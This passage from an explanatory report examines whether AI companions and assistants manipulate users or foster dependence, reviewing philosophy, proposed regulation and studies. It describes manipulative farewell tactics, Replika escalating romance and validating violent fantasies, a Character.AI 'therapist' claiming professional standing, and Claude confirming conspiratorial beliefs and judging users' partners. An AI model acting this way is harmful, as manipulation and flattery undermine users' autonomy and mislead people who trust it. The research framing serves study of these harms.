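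Manipulation may not always reduce a person's autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019), Klenk and Hancock imagine an app that helps users question social expectations and live by their own goals. One user, Cordula, reflects carefully, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses all of these changes, yet Klenk and Hancock sense that the app has too much power over her. They conclude that a person can be manipulated and autonomous at once, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence of that effect. The example is not decisive, because Cordula chose the app for this purpose and it is unclear whether anyone manipulated her, but their demand for evidence is reasonable. If a chatbot's plea takes up half an hour of a user's time, it has interfered with one decision, but showing that she has lost the capacity to run her life would require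 much more evidence.

A plea can even protect autonomy. Suppose the woman has left an abusive partner and is saying goodbye because she is about to drive back to him. If the app's plea keeps her at home, it supports a decision she made when she was thinking clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case involving a human friend. The manipulation in that case seems justified overall, but an honest way of helping would still have been better. The app could help honestly by reminding her why she left and asking whether those reasons have changed.

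### Does manipulation require intent?

Susser and colleagues count only intentional influence as manipulation, and perhaps nobody at the company intended the plea. It could have arisen in at least three ways. A developer may have written an instruction telling the persona to discourage users from leaving. The company may have trained the model to lengthen conversations, as the developers of the companion XiaoIce did by explicitly optimising for engagement, and pleading turned out to lengthen them. Or the model may have learned to plead from human writing, in which lovers and friends often beg each other to stay. Teo and colleagues stress that much of a chatbot's human-likeness comes from language in this way rather than from deliberate design, and that developers may not fully control it.

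Only the developer's written instruction clearly involves an intention to keep users from leaving. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, or deny that the unplanned pleas are manipulation, even though users would experience the same thing. Some philosophers compromise by saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or exert "manipulation-like" influence. Michael Klenk instead defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants a result and disregards whether the method gives the target any reason to go along with it. Applied to companies, this definition makes a chatbot manipulative when its designers took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour.

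Carelessness is the standard of fault that best fits a rights-based approach. Users need protection from a chatbot's pleading whatever caused it, and under the UN Guiding Principles companies are already expected to look for harm before it happens. Marcia Baron argues that a person can manipulate others by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how. A company is similarly reckless if it trains a model for longer conversations and never checks how the model achieves them. A company whose model merely imitated a pleading lover has a better excuse, but only until the pattern shows up in its logs or users' complaints. Requiring intent would give companies a reason not to check how their models behave. Intent should still affect how severely a court punishes them.

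### Alegre's proposed ban

Susie Alegre, the human rights barrister who co-wrote one of the legal tests for manipulation, wants governments to do much more than regulate chatbots' farewells. In *Against the Corporate Capture of Human Connection* (2024), she proposes banning the sale of AI designed to replace human emotional relationships, with heavy penalties for companies that try to evade the ban.

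Alegre argues that companions can separate people from those who love them. One told a 14-year-old boy, who later died by suicide, to stay loyal and ignore other women. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was not sold as a companion, told a married journalist that he did not love his spouse. Alegre compares this to coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships. She thinks that safety prompts and limits on what a chatbot may say do not address users' dependence on it, and that isolated people are easy to manipulate. As a precedent for acting early, she cites European legislators' ban on subliminal advertising, which they passed without waiting for proof that it worked. In The Breaker's interview *Freedom of thought is freedom from manipulation*, she went further and said that anything purporting to replace human interaction "crosses the line into manipulation", whatever it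 says.

An adult who wants such a relationship could reply that the choice is hers. Paternalism means interfering with someone against her will for her own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is an affront even when she is choosing badly, because as long as she keeps the basic ability to consider her options, overriding her shows less respect than letting her make a mistake. Intervention may still be justified despite that disrespect. The philosopher Uma Narayan would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult makes it without serious impairment or outright coercion. Her standard is too minimal to explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife's life. It is a better guide to what the state may forbid, because a government applying a more demanding one would be deciding which relationships are good enough for its citizens.

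Many of these adults also know what they are choosing. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) quotes a Reddit user in a relationship with an AI companion: "I don't doubt the reality of my relationship with her". The School argues that telling people they are talking to code may change little. But if users know it is code and stay anyway, the human-like presentation has not fooled them, and Alegre needs another reason to call it manipulation. Some users report relief from loneliness, and Teo and colleagues say that most documented interactions are harmless (a later section weighs this evidence). A ban would take the product away from the people it helps as well as those it harms.

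Alegre's comparisons support measures short of a ban. Laws against coercive control punish the controlling behaviour and leave people free to form relationships. Prohibiting subliminal advertising took away nothing people had asked for, and the technique's reputed power was probably much exaggerated. Her most serious cases show what can happen, but not how often. As worded, her proposed ban on products "designed to replace" relationships would also miss most of the relevant use, since most people who seek company from AI use general-purpose assistants.

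She still has two good replies to the charge of paternalism. First, she is partly concerned about harm to other people, such as the widow and children of a Belgian man who killed himself after weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot, and preventing harm to others is not paternalism. But prohibition on that ground would require evidence of widespread harm. Second, choosing "knowingly" is harder than it sounds. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* discusses a proposed law that would have users acknowledge that they understand what the companion is, but to choose knowingly they would also need to know what the company is trying to get from them. And if vulnerabilities emerge through use, nobody can know at registration how hard it will be to leave. Consent given on the first day therefore cannot justify everything that follows, and users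 need to be able to change their minds.

### Restricting tactics and leaving the relationship alone

The family law scholar Clare Huntington takes a middle position in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*. She wants to make emotionally responsive AI safer rather than eliminate it, and suggests that regulators ask whether users can detach from a chatbot, whether companies make clear that its care is synthetic, and whether there are safeguards against over-reliance and coercive or abusive intimacy.

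This largely answers the charge of paternalism in the case of the plea. The woman has already decided to go to bed, so a rule against pleading protects her decision from the company rather than replacing her judgement with the state's. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot feigns loneliness to sell a subscription or acts jealous of her friends, and when a provider makes it hard to delete an account. If an adult wants a clingy character, the provider could let her switch one on in advance and off at any time. She would then have endorsed the influence and kept control of it, although the provider would still have to watch for signs that she could no longer switch it off.

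The boundary is harder to draw for warmth than for guilt. "I'll be here all night if you can't sleep" contains no plea, but it may keep a lonely person talking just as long as one would. A company that may not use guilt can instead look for the kind messages that best keep users talking. A broader rule could cover this. Social Media Today reported in July 2026 that new regulations in China forbid companion chatbots from encouraging emotional reliance. Read broadly, that could also rule out ordinary warm farewells, which are much of what users come for. A narrower rule would let chatbots be warm but forbid companies from selecting messages because they keep people from leaving. Inspectors would need access to training objectives and test results, since the conversations alone would not show a breach.

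Some users feel guilty even when the chatbot uses no tactic to provoke guilt. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. They attribute such feelings partly to these relationships having no natural end, and suggest giving companions a happy way to depart, like some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, which left to join a partner. A provider could offer this as a choice, but imposing it on everyone would end relationships that users want to keep, which raises the problem of paternalism again.

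Restricting manipulative tactics does least to address slow changes in how people live. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) treats manipulative design and the erosion of adults' social skills as separate layers of harm. A man could spend five years with a companion that never pleads, lies or hides its purpose, and find that he has forgotten how to talk to people who disagree with him. None of the manipulation tests would detect a problem. The relational account would, but a government acting on it would have to decide how much human company an adult ought to have. Funding places where people can meet, or requiring companies to tell users how their habits have changed, would be easier to justify than forbidding the relationship.

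## Do companions and assistants manipulate their users?

Companion apps plead with users who try to leave, and some popular ones do it more often than not. The main evidence comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. Research on general-purpose assistants has mostly looked at how readily they agree with users and make decisions for them. Users tend to like this behaviour and often ask for it, so it is harder to call manipulation, and companies have less reason to stop it.

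### What apps do when a user says goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots, even though they could just close the window. De Freitas's team found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations across three datasets. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that the team chose this moment because it shows clearly that the user wants to leave. It also gives the app a last chance to change the user's mind.

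The researchers collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. To get each reply, they held a new conversation of four exchanges and then sent a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." Two people read every reply and judged whether it was manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

The companions used six tactics in their manipulative replies. The most common, in 34% of these replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also implied that they would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a secret or a selfie (16%). In 13% of the replies the companion described holding the user back, for example by grabbing an arm, and in 3% it carried on as if the user had not said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

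The apps differed widely. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average is 37%, which matches the "over one-third" in Harvard's summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026). An earlier version of the study gave 43%. That figure probably left out Chai, since the other four apps average 43%, so the drop probably doesn't mean that the apps improved.

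Neither average includes the sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for mental health and wellness. None of its 200 replies was manipulative. A companion can therefore let users leave without manipulating them, but one example is not enough to establish whether the reason is the app's purpose, its business model or its developers' instructions.

The researchers sent these goodbyes themselves, after a few minutes with a companion that had no history with them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they also picked popular characters at random, so the results partly depend on which characters they picked. Someone who has talked to one character every night for a year might get gentler or worse farewells.

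### Why people stayed, and what it cost the company

To find out whether the tactics work, the team ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Five of the replies used tactics from the audit, and the sixth simply wished the person a peaceful day. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

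In another experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended with either one of the same tactics or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table combines the two sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
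| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The most effective was a hint, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," which kept people on the app 82 seconds longer. The paper reports the largest increase as up to 14-fold, though its average message counts give a ratio nearer 16. Both multiples are large mainly because hardly anyone replied to the neutral goodbye.

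People sent some of the extra messages out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell. Three-quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One reassured the chatbot and told it to take care of itself. A neutral goodbye needs no answer, but "one more thing" almost calls for one, so the experiment partly measured the habit of not leaving mid-conversation. The tactic exploits that habit, but someone who just says goodbye again loses very little.

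Participants also rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect. Anger helped explain why people wrote more messages under all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer. This fits the short retorts in the transcripts, such as "You can't stop me". Enjoyment explained none of the effect. In the remaining experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed near 57. The hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

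People who stayed apparently weren't having a better time than those who left, which counts against a company's natural defence that they stayed because they were enjoying themselves. The evidence about enjoyment is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. The researchers assigned the replies at random, but they inferred people's motives from ratings given afterwards, and people who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment.

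Guilt did not explain any of the effect either, but that doesn't show the plea in the bedtime example is harmless, because Jessie was a stranger to the participants. The Replika users who described guilt about "abandoning" a companion had a relationship with it, which a fifteen-minute chat can't reproduce. It is still unknown how such pleas affect attached users over months, or how they affect teenagers, whom the experiments did not include.

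Messages about restraint or suffering made people much more inclined to quit and to warn others. They also made people readier to say that the company deserved to be sued, although even the restraint message scored only 37 out of 100 on that question, compared with 17 for the neutral reply. The hint, which was the most effective tactic, had no significant effect on any of these measures, so market pressure discourages only the cruder tactics.

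De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when an app plays on their fear of missing out. In his own study, however, participants who were asked directly did rate a hint that they might miss out as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. They didn't hold it against the company. According to Harvard, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the chat if they perceive a manipulative intent, so learning to recognise the tactic may offer some protection.

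Reminding users that they are talking to software probably offers less. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas about ongoing research suggesting that almost all users already know this and that knowing it does not change how their brains respond. Her point is consistent with the polite goodbyes people said to Jessie even though they all knew Jessie was an AI.

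The hint is harder for a regulator to judge because it contains no guilt trip or threat, and a friend might say the same thing. Under Sunstein's test, whether it is manipulative would depend on whether it engages the user's judgement. Under the hidden-influence test, it would depend on whether the company used the hint to exploit curiosity without the user realising. A rule against begging and emotional blackmail would not cover the hint, and would mostly forbid tactics that already drive customers away.

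### Six weeks with three chatbots

A four-message test cannot show how a companion behaves after repeated conversations with the same user. For a report that BEUC published with the Sciences Po law clinic, testers held unscripted conversations of about half an hour over six weeks in December 2025 and January 2026. They posed as three invented users, each matched with an app that such a person might choose. "Mark", who wanted a girlfriend, used Replika. "Maya", who was living with a violent partner, talked to a "therapist" on Character.AI, and "Anna", a minor, used Snapchat's My AI.

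Replika quickly turned romantic with Mark, even though its free version was set to "friend", and proposed dates and hotel stays he hadn't asked for. The app awarded points for every message, with more for longer and bolder ones, and gave daily rewards for coming back. It reserved voice messages, selfies and sexual content for paying customers, and showed more prompts to subscribe when the conversation was emotionally or sexually intense. The chatbot's replies seemed to take no account of these interruptions.

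This differs from a manipulative farewell because no single message has to be objectionable. The companion flirts, which Mark wanted, and a separate part of the app asks him to pay for the next step. An inspector who read only the chatbot's messages would miss the sales tactic. These tests suggest that the timing of the paywall is a better target for regulation than the flirting, because a company can offer a romantic companion without asking for money at the most intimate moment.

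Replika also became more compliant. Early on it rejected violent role-play and stressed consent. Later, when Mark described kidnappings or injuries as pranks or fantasies, it became more involved and eventually added suggestions. When he said that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings without challenging him. If anything, Mark influenced Replika rather than being manipulated by it, and it stopped offering the resistance that a decent friend would.

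On Character.AI, the therapist character sometimes claimed professional standing and sometimes denied it, while a small notice under the text box said the character was not real. The character promised Maya confidentiality and presented itself as adequate support. The service emailed her after she had been inactive for a while. My AI, by contrast, refused to flirt, referred Anna to people in her life and did not push its paid version, although it sometimes ended distressing conversations abruptly.

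BEUC acknowledges that results may vary with the version and language, and that the same prompt can produce different replies. A bigger problem is that the testers used only one persona with each app. My AI may have been more careful because Anna was a minor, and Replika might have been more careful with her too. The testers also did not count how often each behaviour occurred, and BEUC campaigns for stricter rules. The tests are best read as a record of what these products can do to a user who pushes in a certain direction.

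### When an assistant takes over the user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a general-purpose assistant, covers a broader kind of harm than manipulation. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the team had access that outsiders lack, but the company was also helping to assess its own product.

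Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions conflict with their values. The accompanying example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting economic needs above nature when she doesn't hold that view. Or it could draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

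Transcripts rarely show what users truly value or what they did next, so the study mainly measures the potential for harm. It compares this to a patient's dependence on a doctor for both information and treatment, which creates an opportunity for harm even if the doctor never abuses it. Similarly, a user who asks Claude to make every decision may be happy with the results but still be vulnerable to harm.

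The researchers used AI models to filter and rate the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each kind of disempowerment. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a loose measure of agreement on a four-level scale. A one-level difference between "mild" and "moderate" can determine whether a conversation is counted in several of the main results, which include everything rated moderate or above.

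Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions were each less common, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At these rates, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

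The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% for software development, which accounted for around 40% of use. People who talk to an assistant as if it were a companion therefore face much more of this risk than the overall rate suggests.

When users' beliefs became distorted, Claude had usually confirmed what they already suspected rather than invented a falsehood. It sometimes used words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" about supposed surveillance by relatives or intelligence agencies. Users then built on each confirmation, and most of these conversations escalated. In cases involving value judgements, users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and Claude judged the people in their lives, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, it wrote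 complete messages for users to send to lovers and relatives, including emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait.

The verdicts on partners count against Claude only under a contestable view of good advice. Sharma and colleagues think an assistant should help people clarify their own values instead of supplying its own. But some partners are abusive, and a woman who asks whether her husband's behaviour is acceptable may need a plain answer. Even if the answer is right, Claude has heard only one side, and a user who asks for a verdict on every quarrel may stop forming her own judgments.

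The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs, and often acted on them, in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude, which they later regretted. Some wrote, "It wasn't me". The researchers detected no harm to value judgements in the main sample.

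Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since people who regret a message may not go back to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the rates could also be too high. When the true rate is one in several thousand, a classifier that wrongly flags even a tiny share of ordinary conversations can considerably inflate the count. The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact figures, and both describe only one company's models in late 2025.

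Most of this conduct does not count as manipulation under the accounts in the previous section, because Claude had no evident hidden aim and users usually asked for what they got. The relational account of autonomy fits better, since the concern is whether people can still run their own lives. Signs of actual harm were more common among users who were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority, although the study can't show whether those attitudes caused the harm.

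### Users like being agreed with

Claude users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average, whether the potential effect was on users' beliefs, values or actions. The share of such interactions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before that increase, but the researchers could not separate their effect from changes in who used Claude and who rated conversations.

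Unlike ratings of different conversations, experiments can show whether agreement was what people liked. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common sycophancy is, meaning a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree at the expense of good advice. Across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often, in relative terms, than humans did. The models also affirmed users in cases that involved deception or illegal conduct.

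Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total, comparing sycophantic and non-sycophantic advice about conflicts. They found that even one sycophantic interaction made people less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, people also became less empathetic and more convinced that they were right.

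An earlier version of the research, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A man who has quarrelled with his sister may therefore spend the conversation thinking about himself, even if he comes away believing nothing false. The analysis was exploratory, so it suggests this mechanism without establishing it.

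Despite these effects, participants trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again. The experiments measured only what people intended to do about their conflicts, so some may still have apologised later. But these results make user satisfaction weaker evidence that a chatbot is good for people. The sister is also affected without having agreed to it, and the user cannot consent on her behalf.

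### How training on approval can go wrong

Developers can build a flattering chatbot without meaning to. They commonly use people's ratings of sample replies to train a separate preference model, which predicts how much people will like a reply. They then train the assistant to give replies that the preference model scores highly.

Suppose a man tells an assistant about an evening when he argued with his sister. In one possible reply, the assistant says she was out of line. In another, it asks how the evening looked to her. If raters choose the first only slightly more often, the preference model can learn to give higher scores to replies that take the user's side. Training then applies that small bias to every kind of quarrel. The raters honestly pick the reply that seems better, and the developers follow the ratings, but the raters never meet the sister or find out whether the siblings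 made up.

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the first link in this chain, because people preferred the flattering replies. Sharma and colleagues tested the next link, whether preference models pick up this bias, on one such model. They wrote 360 artificial prompts meant to draw disempowering replies from an assistant, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best answer from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the share of disempowering answers selected should have risen if the model rewarded disempowerment and fallen if it penalised it.

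The preference model sometimes scored a disempowering answer above a better one, but it did not strongly favour such answers. On these prompts, it failed to correct the problem but showed little sign of causing it. This is weaker evidence against approval-based training than the thumbs-up data might suggest. The result covers only one company's preference model, and training directly on thumbs-up ratings could push a model more strongly towards flattery.

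Training on user approval also poorly explains the manipulative farewells. People disliked the messages about restraint and suffering, and the hint did not add to their enjoyment, so such training should not have favoured any of these replies. The causes already described for the bedtime plea are more likely: a developer's instruction, training for longer conversations, or imitation of human writing. De Freitas's team could not tell which was responsible, or whether the designers knew how common the messages were. A company could repeat the audit on its own app in a few days.

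### Which fixes have researchers tried?

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Cheng's team tried giving sycophantic advice in a neutral, machine-like tone and telling participants that it came from an AI, but neither made any difference. This weakens the case for rules that rely on labels, and it suggests that the substance of the advice matters more than its warmth. A provider might therefore be able to keep a friendly manner and still tell people when they are wrong.

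Changing the substance of the advice does help. In the same experiments, non-sycophantic advice left people more willing to repair their relationships, so a developer who can make a model less agreeable has a remedy. But participants trusted that version less and were less inclined to return. A company that fixes the problem alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good reason for a rule that binds all companies.

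For disempowerment more broadly, Sharma and colleagues compared the ordinary preference model with an idealised one that always chose an empowering answer when one was available. The assistant could often give a more empowering answer than the one the ordinary model selected. The idealised version relied on another AI model to grade each answer, so it shows what better selection could achieve but is not a finished training method. Anthropic has published the prompts behind the study's ratings, so other providers could measure their own assistants in the same way.

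Another obvious change would be to ask users to rate the advice later, once they have seen how it turned out. In the Claude ratings, users who had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it gave much lower ratings than average, so delayed feedback could teach a model not to script people's breakups. But users who had come to believe something false were still grateful and gave higher ratings than average. Asking them again a month later would help only if someone else had changed their minds by then.

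## Do AI companions cause emotional dependence?

A large British trial showed that a chatbot's design can make people more attached to it within a month. Whether companions cause emotional dependence is much less certain. In trials that assigned people to use a chatbot for a few weeks, participants did not become lonelier on average. But no trial has followed the users most likely to become dependent, those who chose a companion themselves and kept it for years.

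### How dependence differs from attachment

Emotional dependence means continuing to rely on a chatbot for emotional needs even though this harms the user or displaces other relationships. A woman who looks forward to her evening chat and misses it during an outage is attached, and a man who spends three hours a day writing a fantasy novel with a chatbot is a heavy user, but those facts alone don't make either of them dependent. A dependent user might stay home with the companion instead of accepting invitations, notice that this is making her lonelier, and still be unable to cut down.

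To show that AI companions cause emotional dependence, a study would have to measure both persistent use and harm, and compare users with similar people who did something else. Most studies measure only attachment, loneliness or time spent with the companion.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, lists four signs psychologists use to recognise attachment. People try to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough security from it to go out and do things. He finds some evidence of all four among companion users. In one study he describes, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The fourth sign is the most useful for telling healthy attachment from dependence, because a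 companion that gives someone the confidence to see friends is not replacing those friends. De Freitas acknowledges that this sign has the weakest evidence of the four.

Addiction research distinguishes "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone who has smoked for twenty years may badly want a cigarette and barely enjoy it. If users want a chatbot more while liking it less, something other than enjoyment is bringing them back.

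Growing more attached to an AI companion while enjoying it less would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't prove dependence. Kirk and colleagues, who designed their trial around this distinction, point out that excitement also fades in long human relationships while attachment deepens. That usually isn't a concern if the relationship still does both people good, so the team also measured whether participants felt understood and whether their wellbeing improved.

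### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Kirk's team used a steering vector to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship while changing as little else as possible. A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair warm and self-disclosing and the other formal, to find a similar list, the steering vector. Adding it to the model's internal numbers at one stage of processing makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes formal ones more likely.

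The trial set the dose by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. At 0, the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) behaved as usual. At +1, it joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had personal experiences, while at −1 it was cold and impersonal.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can override it by asking the model to behave differently. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models that had only instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model hardly moved. The vector that steered models towards relationships also made them much more sycophantic, so the trial cannot fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

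The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults and randomly assigned each one a setting. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, and dropout was similar at every setting. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

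People's preference for the relationship-seeking versions (those above zero) faded quickly. After the first session, people rated them 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding versions (those below zero). By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people had come to like the relationship-seeking versions somewhat less and the relationship-avoiding ones more. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A developer who collects ratings after single conversations, as is usual in training, would see the 11-point advantage and not the later decline.

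Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended. Relationship-seeking versions of the model raised this "separation distress" by 6 points on average. It also increased over the month with every version, slightly faster with the friendlier ones, while people's sense that the model understood them declined. Those who had used relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, but a single session had no such effect a month later.

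Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate warmth setting of +0.5, and the most effusive version put people off. The median model released in 2025 behaved like a setting of about +0.28, so ordinary assistants were still below the peak, but their scores were rising towards it. A rule against extravagant displays of emotion would not cover the moderate warmth at which these effects were strongest.

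Memory made little difference to attachment, which is surprising because some users react strongly when a companion remembers a friend's visit. People still found relationship-seeking versions without memory more personalised than cold ones. Four weeks may also be too short for a shared history to affect attachment much.

The trial found no measurable improvement in emotional or social health from using relationship-seeking versions rather than relationship-avoiding ones. Both health scores combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing. The average difference between versions was 0.00 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people ordinarily vary) for emotional health, with a margin of 0.05 either way. For social health it was 0.04, which chance could explain. These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small average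 effects, good or bad. The relationship-seeking versions did lift people's mood by about 2.5 points immediately after a chat, but this benefit shrank over the month.

People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, people who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had not changed. This suggests that the personal conversations did no harm but took time that could have gone to something better. However, people were not randomly assigned between studies, so the comparison with the single-session group is weaker evidence than comparisons within the main trial.

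### Is wanting more and liking less a form of dependence?

Kirk's team also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23.0% of participants, wanting had risen while liking had fallen, a pattern the researchers call a dependency profile. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When the researchers combined relationship-seeking with personal conversations, one more person showed it for every 11.

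"Dependency" is too strong a word for this profile. Nobody had to suffer harm, lose contact with friends or try to stop and fail to fit it. The researchers placed everyone in one of four groups, so some people will have landed in this one only because their ratings fluctuated. Most of the increase in separation distress also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and a little sadness at an ending is normal. The comparison between versions is more reliable than the 23.0% figure, since these problems should affect users of both versions about equally. A gap of one person in 23, or about four percentage points, is small but would matter for a product with millions of users.

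The trial's safeguards also prevented the researchers from observing dependence as defined here. The researchers decided how warm the model was and how long people talked to it, and paid them £12 an hour to do so. Participants could not stay up late talking to it or miss social events for it. They had not picked a character, named it or confided in it for a year. People who seek out a companion may be more susceptible than this cross-section of adults, or they may get more from the relationship because it suits them. Random assignment makes the trial convincing about cause and effect, but it removes the choices that would reveal dependence.

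### When people choose how much to use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT gave 981 people access to ChatGPT for 28 days and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But people who chose to use ChatGPT more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in.

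The researchers did not randomise how much time people spent with the chatbot, so heavier use may not have caused this pattern. A man going through a breakup, for example, is likely to be lonelier, go out less and spend more time talking to ChatGPT, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot had no effect on him. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more socially attracted to it also reported more emotional dependence, but trust and attraction may not have caused it either.

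Averages can also hide a badly affected minority. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A sample of 981 people may include only a few such users.

A stronger test of dependence is whether participants keep using the chatbot after the study ends. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to use Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days.

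In total, 155 participants completed the study. Replika users ended up no more or less lonely than the word-game players, and their relationships with other people were no better or worse. Four weeks later, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game group.

This result is evidence against the idea that companions make anyone who tries them dependent, but it is weaker evidence about people who want one. The researchers had asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which ruled out many of the conversations that create a bond, and daily word puzzles are unusually good at bringing people back. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study also had only about an even chance of detecting a difference of a third of a standard deviation in loneliness.

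The groups did differ in one respect. After one and two weeks, Replika users reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the study. Participants were not asked whose company they wanted. The chats may have made them want more human contact, or left them wanting something that Replika did not provide.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, in which 89 people used a chatbot for social and emotional conversations and 60 carried on as normal. Attachment rose among the chatbot users, but dependency did not.

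### Do companions relieve loneliness?

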